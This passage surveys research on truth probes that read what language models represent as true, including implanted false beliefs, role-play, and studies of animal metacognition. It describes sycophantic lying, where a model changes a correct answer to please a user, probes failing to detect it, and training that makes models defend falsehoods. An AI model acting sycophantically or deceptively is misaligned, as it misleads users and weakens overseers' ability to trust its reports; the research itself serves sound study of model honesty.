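Better data might fix the trouble with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a more general problem would remain. To train or test a probe with labels, researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes. Such statements also tend to be widely believed, to appear in textbooks and to be easy to check online. A probe that detected any of these properties would score just as well as one that detected truth. Researchers can remove some of the overlap by including false statements that many people believe, such as the claim that humans use only a tenth of their brains. A probe for popular belief should classify that claim as true. But each such example rules out only some of the alternatives, and researchers can't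 supply labels for the disputed questions where they would most like to use the probe.

Dropping the labels does not remove the problem either. For any statement *x* and any property *P*, such as being widely believed,

Pr(*x* is true and has *P*) + Pr(*x* is false or lacks *P*) = 1.

A probe for "true and widely believed" could therefore satisfy the consistency condition as well as a probe for "true".

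Even a probe that predicted the truth perfectly might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate, but they are not the uncle's opinions and he doesn't use them when he invests. Similarly, probes are trained to extract accurate predictions from the model's activations, whether or not the model uses that information. A probe's output of 0.9 also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is 90 per cent confident. The confidence loss, for example, pushes every output towards 0 or 1, even if the model is unsure.

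### Changing the activations

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to answer these objections with cleaner statements and with experiments that altered the activations. Their statements covered city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They also negated some statements and joined others with "and" or "or".

A truth probe might only detect whether a sentence is probable text, since language models compute the probability of text. Negated statements help distinguish truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2 70B assigns the highest probability of any country to France, which would make the sentence false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 for the negated statements about cities and −0.89 for the negated translations. The model's activations still separated true sentences from false ones in the right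 order, which would not have happened if they had reflected only probability.

To find where the model stores this information, Marks and Tegmark gave it some labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and one layer at a time, and measured how far each replacement pushed the model towards answering "TRUE". Replacing the activations for the city's name had an effect, as expected. Replacing those at the end of the sentence, where the model could have stored whether the whole statement was true, also had an effect.

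They then looked for a truth direction in these activations by subtracting the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones:

*θ* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻.

This is simpler than training a list of weights, which may tilt the direction to compensate for other features of the sentences. The simple direction classified statements roughly as well as the trained weights and had more influence on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark made the model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by shifting its activations. So in this task the model uses the information that the probe detects, unlike the uncle in Levinstein and Herrmann's example.

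The results depended on the size of the model. In the version of LLaMA-2 with 13 billion weights, the direction that separated true from false statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" was opposite to the one for "*x* is smaller than *y*", so a probe trained on one form would have labeled true statements of the other form as false, and false ones as true. In the version with 70 billion weights, both forms separated along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark think that small models represent more superficial features, and that a more abstract representation of truth develops as models grow.

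Such a representation can develop even though pretraining uses no true-or-false labels. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, point out that true statements may tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A network that has read a few sentences of a flat-earth pamphlet can better predict the next ones if it represents these sentences as false. They trained a very small network on text with this pattern. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions. If large models learn this way, their truth directions may partly reflect how reliable a text is, as well as whether each sentence is true.

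### Four requirements for a belief-like representation

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The representation should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it.

**Accuracy.** The representation should mostly be right about things that the model has had every chance to learn. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. They compare it to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one must first assume that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Current probes easily pass this test on plain facts. From the fourth layer on, the probes that Poulis and colleagues trained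 on cities were almost perfect on unseen examples.

**Coherence.** A representation of truth should classify related statements consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference. Poulis and colleagues tested how probes handled negation across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how often a probe scored a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect and 0 is exactly backwards. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on plain statements scored close to 0 on negated ones, but by the middle layers they did well. The early layers may represent something like a close association between "Paris" and "France", which matches truth only when the statement isn't negated.

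This doesn't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann had used late layers. But their model was older, and they used the more flexible kind of probe with less tidy sentences. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that probes generalise well, though according to Poulis and colleagues its results were stronger for logical transformations than for general-knowledge questions. The evidence for coherence is therefore fairly good for simple logical relations. Herrmann and Levinstein would also like a model's degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability, which these experiments do not test.

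**Uniformity** requires that the same way of reading the representation work for every subject. The results are mixed. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Similarly, in arithmetic, probes trained on one-step sums did much worse on two-step sums, and probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums.

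Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the truth direction. For plain facts about cities, the directions with and without the question were almost at right angles. But the question helped some probes generalize. With it, probes trained on two-step sums scored 0.96 on average on simple facts about cities. Asking a model to judge a statement may lead it to represent the statement's truth in a more standard way. All the models in these experiments had fewer than ten billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

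In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and facts within fiction, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than chance on what they call sycophantic lying. To produce examples of it, they asked the model a science question, then asked again, adding that the user was an expert and preferred a different answer. They kept the cases in which the model changed its answer.

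Calling this "lying" assumes that the model still believed its first answer. Someone who claims a doctorate in mathematics gives it some reason to change that answer, so a few of these cases may be honest reversals that a truth probe should not flag. Still, probes trained on the other kinds of truth (except ethics) did better at this task when the model had only been pretrained (0.74) than in the finished chatbot (0.62). Further training seems to move the representation of sycophantic answers away from that of ordinary falsehoods.

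Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their kinds of data together, and it did well on each kind. A general truth direction therefore exists, even though a probe trained on one subject may not find it. They then removed the general directions from the activations and found others that worked for only one subject. They conclude that models have truth directions of many degrees of generality.

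Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement. A model that tracked the truth in a different way for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not check a probe on known facts and then rely on it to find out what the model believes about an open question.

**Use.** The model should rely on the representation as a believer relies on a belief. Suppose a user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should become more likely to recommend the newspaper. Marks and Tegmark's interventions meet a narrower version of this test, in which the model's task is to say whether a statement is true.

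Ying and colleagues tested the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Shifting the activations along directions specific to one subject raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, while shifting them along the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. These effects are small, and they changed the model's confidence without reliably changing which answer was more probable.

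One explanation Ying and colleagues offer is that the general direction is a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence what the model says. If so, the most convenient direction for monitoring a model could be one the model doesn't use. Of the four requirements, use has the weakest support, but it matters most for honesty, because a representation that has no influence on a model's answers can't make them honest.

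### False beliefs that researchers implant

Accuracy is an imperfect test of whether a probe detects a model's beliefs, because beliefs can be false. If a model is wrong about something, a probe for belief should classify the falsehood as true, while a probe for truth should not. Researchers cannot distinguish the two probes using ordinary training data if the model is right about everything in it, but they can do so by deliberately giving the model a false belief.

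Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were about recent events that never happened. Others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Another was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They tried persuasive prompts, editing the weights associated with a claim, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents from a world where the claim was true, along with as many ordinary web pages.

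A model that believed the claim about cakes should use it in related tasks as well as repeat it. Slocum and colleagues therefore asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens get. They also tested whether the model would abandon the claim when challenged. In one test, they told it that someone had just trained it on a falsehood and that it should answer from common sense. In another, they had a second model generate arguments against the claim for four turns.

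Models trained on the documents used most of the claims in their work and stuck to them under pressure, sometimes trying to convince the other model. Prompted models also used the claims but often gave them up when challenged. Editing the weights worked poorly throughout. Training on documents was less reliable for the most absurd claims. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage, so it is hard to say either that the model believed the law or that it didn't.

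Slocum and colleagues then applied a truth probe trained on general knowledge. For most of the claims implanted by document training, the probe classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false. This is some of the best evidence that truth probes can track what a model believes even when the belief is wrong. But the probe gave similar results for most of the claims given in a prompt, which the model abandoned much more easily. The model may have believed the prompt until it had a reason to doubt it, or its activations may have represented the claims as true according to the prompt without the model believing them.

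A stricter test looked for any direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 claims they had not implanted, and trained each probe on 59 of the 60, leaving out a different claim each time. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which were all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

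Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that the model secretly knew the other claims were false. They found that the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and think the probes may have relied on this difference. A model can still believe a claim even if the belief carries traces of how it was acquired.

### Whether a role-playing model believes its lines

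A model playing Darwin may say that an invisible aether carries light. In a June 2026 paper, Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether such roles change what a model represents as true. They studied 15 historical personas, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they produced 120 falsehoods the person would probably have believed and 120 falsehoods on similar topics the person would have rejected.

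They gave the model these roles in several ways. The simplest was a prompt describing the character. They also used ordinary persona fine-tuning, which trained the model on 300 questions answered in character. A more thorough method, which they call Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit the description, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself.

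For comparison, they also trained a model on bad medical advice. This kind of narrow training can make a model express harmful views on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment.

They used truth probes to measure how far each method moved false claims towards the region of true ones, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. They also made the model assert a false claim, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often it defended the claim. They separately tested whether the model would reason from the claim by asking a question whose answer depended on it.

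| Training | Probe shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary persona fine-tuning** | +0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| **Character training** | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| **Narrow harmful training** | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe shifts are not quite comparable. The first two concern things people believed in the past, while the figure for harmful training concerns falsehoods about historical evils, such as denials of the Holocaust. To get the figure for character training, the researchers also subtracted the shift for falsehoods the persona would have rejected. That figure comes from layer 30. At layer 56, where they measured the effect of harmful training, the figure for character training was +0.20.

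After ordinary persona fine-tuning, the model answered questions about its name, birthplace and occupation in character 98 per cent of the time. But false claims that its character would have believed reached only 0.43 on the probe's scale, compared with 0.86 for true statements accepted in the character's time. When challenged, the model defended those true statements 65 per cent of the time, so it was not simply giving in every time. It often withdrew false claims while staying in character. For example, a model playing Darwin might admit in Victorian prose that the aether does not exist.

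The model seems to represent what a character would say separately from what is true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish the falsehoods a persona would believe from those it would reject. The probe was right 95 per cent of the time, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction.

So a model that plays a role after a prompt or ordinary fine-tuning mostly does not believe its lines. This is a problem for the view that a chatbot is only ever playing roles, because some representation of the facts appears to stay the same when the role changes. A defender could answer that the probe detects what the default assistant character would say, or what reliable texts say. Either way, a line about the aether is not an honest report of what the model represents as true, though it need not be a lie if the model is performing rather than asserting.

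The answer is less clear after character training. The trained model defended most of its character's false beliefs, and it denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The probe's output also shifted, but only enough to suggest that the model had partly adopted the character's view of the world. In a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, the shift was +0.09 and the model defended 42 per cent of the claims.

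Harmful training changed the probe results more, even with the same number of training examples. With about 7,000 examples each, harmful training shifted the probe by +0.44, while training the model to play Ada Lovelace shifted it by +0.17. Models trained on bad medical advice may therefore come to accept some of the terrible things they say. But they also defended falsehoods about ordinary facts, for which the probe hardly moved, so some of the 56 per cent reflects a general reluctance to back down. That reluctance does not explain all of it, because the Llama model defended ordinary truths only 35 per cent of the time.

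For individual claims, probe scores were somewhat related to results on the behavioural test. After ordinary persona fine-tuning, the model defended about 7 per cent of claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average, and about 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above. Probe scores would predict any single answer poorly, but the difference suggests that the probe measures something related to the model's commitments.

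In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, prompts often led the probe to classify a false claim as true. Sturgeon and colleagues used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, but found that assigning it a character in a prompt had little effect on the probe's classifications. The most likely reason for the difference is that Slocum and colleagues tried to persuade the model of a claim, while Sturgeon and colleagues told it to play a character. The teams also used different measurement methods, but Sturgeon and colleagues found that using the other team's method made little difference to their results.

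### What a probe result shows about belief

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that two drugs are safe to take together, and a truth probe classifies this statement as false. The chatbot may have contradicted its own best estimate, or the probe may have failed to measure that estimate. Probes trained on simple facts are unreliable when a statement takes several steps to assess, and this one might require combining several facts about the drugs. The probe might also be responding to something that usually goes with falsehood, such as an unusual combination of names.

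Researchers could test the probe on other pairs of drugs whose effects are known, using reworded and negated statements. They could then shift the activations towards "true" or "false" and see whether the chatbot's other advice changed, such as whether it would include both drugs in a treatment plan. If the probe stayed accurate and the advice changed accordingly, it would be reasonable to say that the chatbot had information contradicting its own statement and that this information could guide what it did.

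A result of "true" would not show that the chatbot's answer is safe to trust either. The chatbot may sincerely hold a false belief, which would still endanger the patient, or it may be misleading the patient in a way that the probe fails to detect, as probes trained on plain facts failed to detect most sycophantic answers. Even if no probe could separate true from false statements about drugs, the chatbot might still have beliefs about them. Poulis and colleagues looked only for a single direction at the last token, and they note that a network could spread the information over many tokens or encode it in a more complicated way.

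How much this evidence shows about belief depends on the theory of belief. A representationalist would give the most weight to successful interventions, and a dispositionalist would give the most weight to tests like the challenges used by Sturgeon and colleagues. John Searle could accept every measurement and still deny that the model believes anything.

Researchers can use a probe to find out what a model represents as true, but this does not show that the model can detect the same state in itself and use it in a report.

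## How animals act on their own uncertainty

Honest speakers need some access to the beliefs they report. Animals can't say that they're unsure, so psychologists have built tests in which an animal shows its uncertainty by what it chooses. These experiments are relevant to machines because "I don't know" is also a report, and the animal research suggests how simple a system could be and still give that answer at the right times. Researchers have since adapted some of the designs for language models.

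### Tests that an animal can decline

J. David Smith and colleagues published the first such test in 1995, which Hampton describes in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*. A bottlenosed dolphin heard a tone and had to press one paddle if the pitch was 2,100 Hz and another if it was between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz. The dolphin made more mistakes as the lower tones approached 2,100 Hz. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the trial with an easy one using a 1,200 Hz tone. The dolphin seldom pressed it after low tones and pressed it more often as the pitch approached 2,100 Hz.

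The dolphin may have declined hard trials because it noticed that it was unsure, or because it had learned that tones around 2,090 Hz, which are hard every time, rarely earned a reward. Hampton suggests testing which explanation is right by moving the task to a new range, with 3,100 Hz as the target. A dolphin that had learned to decline when unsure would keep declining the hard trials, while one that had learned which tones to avoid would have to learn the new ones.

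Robert Hampton's experiment, published in 2001, tested the memory of rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw a picture. After a delay, but before the test appeared, it could accept or decline the test. If it accepted and then picked the picture it had seen, it got a favourite reward. If it declined, it got a guaranteed but less attractive reward. On some trials it had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on the forced ones.

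Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60 per cent of trials and otherwise guesses among four pictures. It will score 60 + 40/4 = 70 per cent on tests it can't decline. If it declines tests at random, it will also score 70 per cent on the tests it accepts. If it declines exactly the tests where it has forgotten the picture, it will score 100 per cent on the rest. A higher score on accepted tests than on forced ones therefore means that something connected with memory influences the choice.

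Hampton also left out the picture on some trials, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the tests that followed. They also declined more often after long delays. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* extends the method from memory of single pictures to memory of the order of events.

In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal reported a similar result in rats. According to Scientific American's *Rat-Think*, the rats had learned to classify noises as short (2 to 3.6 seconds) or long (4.4 to 8 seconds). After hearing a noise, a rat could take the test or decline it. A correct answer earned six pellets, a wrong one earned none, and declining earned three (Crystal 2019). The rats declined more often when the noise was harder to classify. Their accuracy fell as the noises got harder, and it fell further when they had to take the test than when they chose to.

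A rat that guessed between the two levers would also earn three pellets on average, so declining made its reward certain but no larger on average. *Metacognition in the rat (n.) (2022)*, a blog post, suggests that the rats may instead have learned three categories, short, medium and long, with declining as the response to "medium". A rat that heard a medium noise and couldn't decline would have to pick a lever at random, which would explain its poor accuracy on forced tests. Hampton also thinks the rats could have learned which noises to avoid, because Foote and Crystal didn't test them on a new range of durations.

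### Four explanations of the same behaviour

Psychologists often approach such cases with Morgan's canon, C. Lloyd Morgan's nineteenth-century rule against crediting an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one would explain its behaviour just as well. Morgan's terrier Tony learned to open a garden gate by trial and error, though it looked like insight to anyone who hadn't watched him learn. Critics object that nobody has ranked mental processes clearly enough to apply the rule. Morgan later allowed richer explanations for species that show independent signs of high intelligence.

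In his review, Hampton follows the spirit of the canon by asking which simpler explanations each experiment rules out. He distinguishes private from public information. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, which nobody else can do for you. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, the friend can judge about as well as you can. Only the first case requires privileged access, meaning information about a system's own states that an observer could not get from its inputs alone.

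Hampton considers introspection and three explanations that don't need privileged access. An animal may respond to cues in the test, such as a tone's pitch. It may respond to its own behaviour, for instance by declining whenever it has hesitated. Or the possible responses may compete. An animal that knows the answer reaches for it at once, while one that doesn't is slower and so more likely to do something else, such as press the "decline" paddle.

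Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes while a chimpanzee or orangutan was watching. The apes could bend down and look through the tubes before choosing, and they did so mainly when they hadn't seen where the food went. In another experiment, Nate Kornell and colleagues had monkeys bet video tokens, later exchanged for food, on whether they had just answered correctly. The monkeys bet more after right answers than after wrong ones, and kept doing so when the task changed from perception to memory.

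Hampton rates the alternatives to introspection as follows.

| Experiment | Cues in the test | The animal's own behaviour | Competing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dolphin and tones (1995)** | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| **Apes or monkeys and tubes** | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| **Monkeys placing bets** | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| **Rats and noises (2007)** | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
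| **Monkeys and remembered pictures (2001)** | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

The monkeys bet after they answered, so the two responses could not compete, but a monkey could have bet low whenever it had answered slowly. In the 2001 experiment, the monkeys had to decide whether to take the test before they saw it, so they could not have relied on their own hesitation over the answer. They might have recognised from their posture that they were inattentive, but this would explain the trials without a picture only if seeing a picture made them attentive.

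Hampton tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely explanation of the 2001 result. Hampton (2019) is more confident that some monkeys introspect. Pigeons have not reliably passed tests of this kind, although an animal capable of introspection could still fail because of poor attention or impulse control.

### Acting on uncertainty without representing it

Hampton's list leaves out a subtler possibility, which the philosopher Peter Carruthers has defended since 2008. He argues that these animals think flexibly, but only about the world. Their beliefs and desires come in degrees, and a weak belief affects behaviour differently from a strong one. An animal's uncertainty can therefore change what it does without the animal representing that it is uncertain.

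Suppose a monkey has to judge whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse. Let *m* be the true value, positive for dense patterns and negative for sparse ones. The monkey's senses are noisy, so the evidence it receives is

*x* = *m* + noise,

where the noise follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The monkey answers "dense" when *x* is above 0.5 and "sparse" when it is below −0.5, and opts out when *x* falls in between. On a forced test it goes by whether *x* is positive or negative. The results are as follows.

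| True value *m* | Opts out | Correct on forced tests | Correct on chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 38% | no right answer | no right answer |
| **0.5** | 34% | 69% | 76% |
| **1** | 24% | 84% | 91% |
| **2** | 6% | 98% | 99% |

This monkey opts out more often on hard trials and does better on the tests it chooses to take. Yet its rule uses only *x*, an estimate of how dense the dots are, and doesn't refer to the monkey's own mind. If the monkey could speak and said "I don't know" whenever *x* fell between the two limits, it would say so at appropriate times.

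The model easily explains the dolphin's and the rats' choices, and shows why higher accuracy on chosen tests isn't enough to establish self-monitoring. But in real experiments the animal also has to know what opting out is worth. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, suggest that an animal imagines the likely results of each option, finds a probable failure unattractive, and picks the safer option. They cite capuchin monkeys, which made poor use of the chance to opt out when they had two options and could be right half the time by guessing. When Beran and colleagues gave them six options, so that guessing would succeed less than 20 per cent of the time, they began to opt out sensibly. Capuchins may just mind risk less than macaques do.

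Hampton's 2001 experiment is harder to explain with the first-order account, because the monkeys chose before there was anything on the screen to judge. A defender can say that a monkey tries to recall the picture and declines the test if it can't. The monkey would then need to think only about the picture, not about its memory. But its choice must still depend on whether it managed to recall the picture, which is a fact about the monkey. To accommodate this, the account must distinguish being affected by a failure to recall from representing that failure. The behavior of Kornell's monkeys is also hard to explain this way, because a rule about dots would not carry over to a memory task. The monkeys would need something more general, such as an expectation of reward that any kind of evidence could raise or lower.

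Carruthers and Williams treat the search for hidden food similarly. An ape that looks into the tubes may be curious about where the food is without also thinking "I don't know where the food is". Rats may search less flexibly. Iwasaki and Taniuchi (2023), in *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, gave four rats a chance to look at a cue that would be gone by the time of the test. The rats explored no more than in a task where the cue stayed in place.

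Smith's team defended its work mainly against explanations based on learned associations. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) think these explain some of the important results poorly. Carruthers and Williams agree, but they object that one process can control another without being *about* it. Attention, for example, selects among the things we see, but we don't call it a thought about seeing.

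Carruthers and Williams also cite a study of people. Nicholson and colleagues gave adults with and without autism a version of the monkeys' opt-out task, and asked them how confident they were in their answers. How well people did on one task had almost no correlation with how well they did on the other. The autistic adults did as well as the others at opting out but less well at stating their confidence. The ability to understand other people's minds predicted how well people stated their confidence, but not how well they opted out. This suggests that people use different abilities to act on uncertainty and to report it, and that they report it partly by interpreting themselves as they would interpret someone else. A near-zero correlation can also arise when tests measure individual differences poorly, and Carruthers and Williams accept that there could be two separate kinds of metacognition.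 But if they are right, an animal that opts out well may still lack the ability people use to tell others how sure they are.

### Confidence signals in a rat's brain

Behaviour alone may not settle the dispute, so some researchers have measured brain activity. In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to smell a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which was stronger. While the rats waited to find out whether they had earned a reward, the researchers recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to evaluate outcomes. Many of these neurons fired at rates that reflected how likely the choice was to be right.

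In the dots example, the distance of *x* from 0 can serve as a measure of confidence. On forced tests, as *m* goes from 0 to 2, the average distance rises from 0.80 to 2.06 when the answer is right but falls to 0.37 when it is wrong, because on an easy trial the noise occasionally pushes *x* just over to the wrong side but hardly ever far over. A confidence signal in the rats should therefore grow stronger as trials get easier if the answer is right, and weaker if it is wrong. A signal that tracked only the difficulty of the odour would change in the same way whether the answer was right or wrong. Kepecs and colleagues found the pattern expected of a confidence signal. When they made the rats wait longer for the reward, the rats were also more likely to give up and start a new trial after choices for which the model implied low confidence.

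This neural evidence is stronger than opting out alone, because it identifies an internal signal that reflects more than the features of the stimulus. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, include it in the behavioural and neural evidence that advanced the debate about animals. They point out that one state can vary with another without being about it. The neurons' activity could mean "I probably chose correctly", which is about the rat's decision, or "A reward is probably coming", which is about the world. The rat would wait or leave at the same times in either case.

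### Chimpanzees that change their minds

In these experiments an animal responds to how strong its evidence is. People can also learn that their evidence was misleading, and Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees can too in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Science, 2025). They ran five experiments at a sanctuary in Uganda, each with 15 to 23 chimpanzees, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can’t We?* (2025).

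Researchers hid food in one of two boxes, gave a chimpanzee evidence that it was in a particular box and let the chimpanzee choose. They then gave it evidence for the other box and let it choose again. Seeing the food was stronger evidence than hearing something rattle, and a rattle was stronger evidence than a few crumbs. The chimpanzees usually switched if the new evidence was stronger and usually kept their first choice if it was weaker. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, says in Krywko (2025), *The evolution of rationality*, that many other animals would probably pass this test.

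The next two experiments were harder. In one, the researchers added a third box with no evidence of food, then took away the box with the strongest evidence. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with weak evidence over the one with none, so they had apparently kept track of their second-best option. In the other, described by ScienceAlert, the researchers either rattled the same food again or let the chimpanzees hear a second piece drop into the box. The chimpanzees responded more to the new piece than to the repeated rattle. An animal that only added up the sounds would have treated both as more evidence.

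In the last experiment, described in the conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees (2026)*, the researchers undermined evidence that a chimpanzee had already used. The chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In a visual version, the chimpanzee had seen an apple through blurry glass, and the experimenter revealed either a picture of an apple stuck to a screen or a clear screen. The 22 chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often after the stone or the picture, and the effect was similar for sounds and sights. Engelmann told Krywko that the animals followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases across the study, and that about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern.

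Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees represented and weighed their evidence explicitly. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Engelmann says the results are very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, agrees but takes no position on what that reflection consists of.

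A first-order explanation still seems possible. Suppose the apple is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and there is also a 20 per cent chance of a stone in the first box, wherever the apple is. Both apples and stones rattle. If the first box rattles, the probability that it holds the apple rises from 50 per cent to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83 per cent.

If the experimenter then shows that there is a stone in the box, the rattle would have happened with or without an apple, so the probability returns to 50 per cent. A few crumbs near the other box would now be enough to tip the choice. This calculation is about apples, stones and noises, not beliefs or evidence as such. It does require the chimpanzee to remember why it favoured the first box, or at least to connect the stone with the earlier noise. That is much more than a fixed response to rattling, and it supports calling the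 chimpanzee's state a belief more strongly than the opt-out results do, though reflecting on the belief may require more.

The conference abstract also reports another experiment, in which a competitor chose the opposite box. Chimpanzees changed their choice more often when they could see that only the competitor had evidence than when only they had it, although the statistical evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.043). To respond this way, they had to take account of what another chimpanzee could have seen. If they can do that for others, they may be able to do it for themselves, which is how Carruthers thinks people come to know their own minds.

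### Metacognition and experience

Metacognition might be evidence of felt experience, because people who notice that they are unsure are usually conscious of it. Comstock (2019) argues that metacognition is conscious by definition, since it is hard to see how anyone could think about their own thoughts without being aware of doing so. But by that definition, nobody can call a rat's behaviour metacognitive until they have shown that the rat is conscious. Proust (2019) questions whether metacognition must involve thoughts about thoughts, which would require concepts such as knowledge. Hampton allows that introspection may not need consciousness, and notes that people learn skills and form associations without awareness.

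The answer also depends on one's theory of consciousness. On higher-order theories such as David Rosenthal's, an animal with no awareness of its own mental states feels nothing. Carruthers, in *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, accepts such a theory and concludes that many animals probably have no felt experience. He thinks this would matter less to psychology than people expect, because felt experience may do very little even in human thinking. Someone who rejects higher-order theories can hold that a pigeon feels pain even if it can't monitor its memory. On that view, the pigeon's failure on these tests has no bearing on whether it is conscious.

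Blindsight provides a more direct comparison between people and animals. Patients with blindsight guess correctly about things they say they don't see, and in 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig found something similar in monkeys. As Hampton describes it, the monkeys accurately located a stimulus when they had to, but in a separate task that let them indicate whether a stimulus was present, they responded as if nothing was there. This suggests that their response, like the patients' statements, reflects a lack of visual experience.

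The monkeys may also just have been cautious. Suppose a faint stimulus produces evidence averaging 1, against 0 where there is no stimulus, with the same noise as before. A monkey that responds "present" only when the evidence exceeds 2 will do so for 16 per cent of the stimuli. If it has to pick which of two places contains the stimulus, it can compare the evidence from each and will be right 76 per cent of the time. Caution about weak evidence would then explain both results. A human patient's description can help distinguish not seeing something from seeing it faintly, but a monkey can't give one.

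Human blindsight shows that information can guide a choice without the usual visual experience or the confidence that goes with it, but this doesn't mean that confidence requires experience, because the same injury could remove both. Some patients report a feeling that something happened although they saw nothing. That feeling is still an experience, so these patients are not an example of metacognition without any experience.

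Ben-Haim and colleagues tested healthy monkeys for signs of awareness, using a task in which people respond in opposite ways depending on whether they see something consciously or process it without awareness. Bownds (2021), in *Evidence that monkeys have conscious awareness of self*, reports that rhesus monkeys showed both patterns. This supports the view that monkeys see some things consciously and process others without awareness, assuming the same behaviour has the same cause in both species. The result is about vision, so the title's mention of self-awareness goes beyond it.

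### What the connection principle's defenders and critics could conclude

Searle's connection principle holds that every belief must be open to consciousness. A defender of the principle can accept nearly all of these findings. A monkey that declines a test because it cannot recall a picture can presumably recall it on other trials, perhaps consciously. The principle doesn't require the monkey to think about its own thoughts, so Searle could be right about belief even if Carruthers is right about opting out. A defender could also treat the blindsight monkeys as Searle treated human patients, as having states that could become conscious if an injury didn't block them.

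A critic would answer that consciousness plays no part in explaining the rats' behavior. The strength of a rat's evidence and the value of its options predict when it will decline, and a neural signal predicts when it will stop waiting. If psychologists can explain this behavior without asking whether the rat's states could become conscious, the critic sees no reason to require this for belief. The defender can reply that an explanation of what a state does may leave out what makes it a belief.

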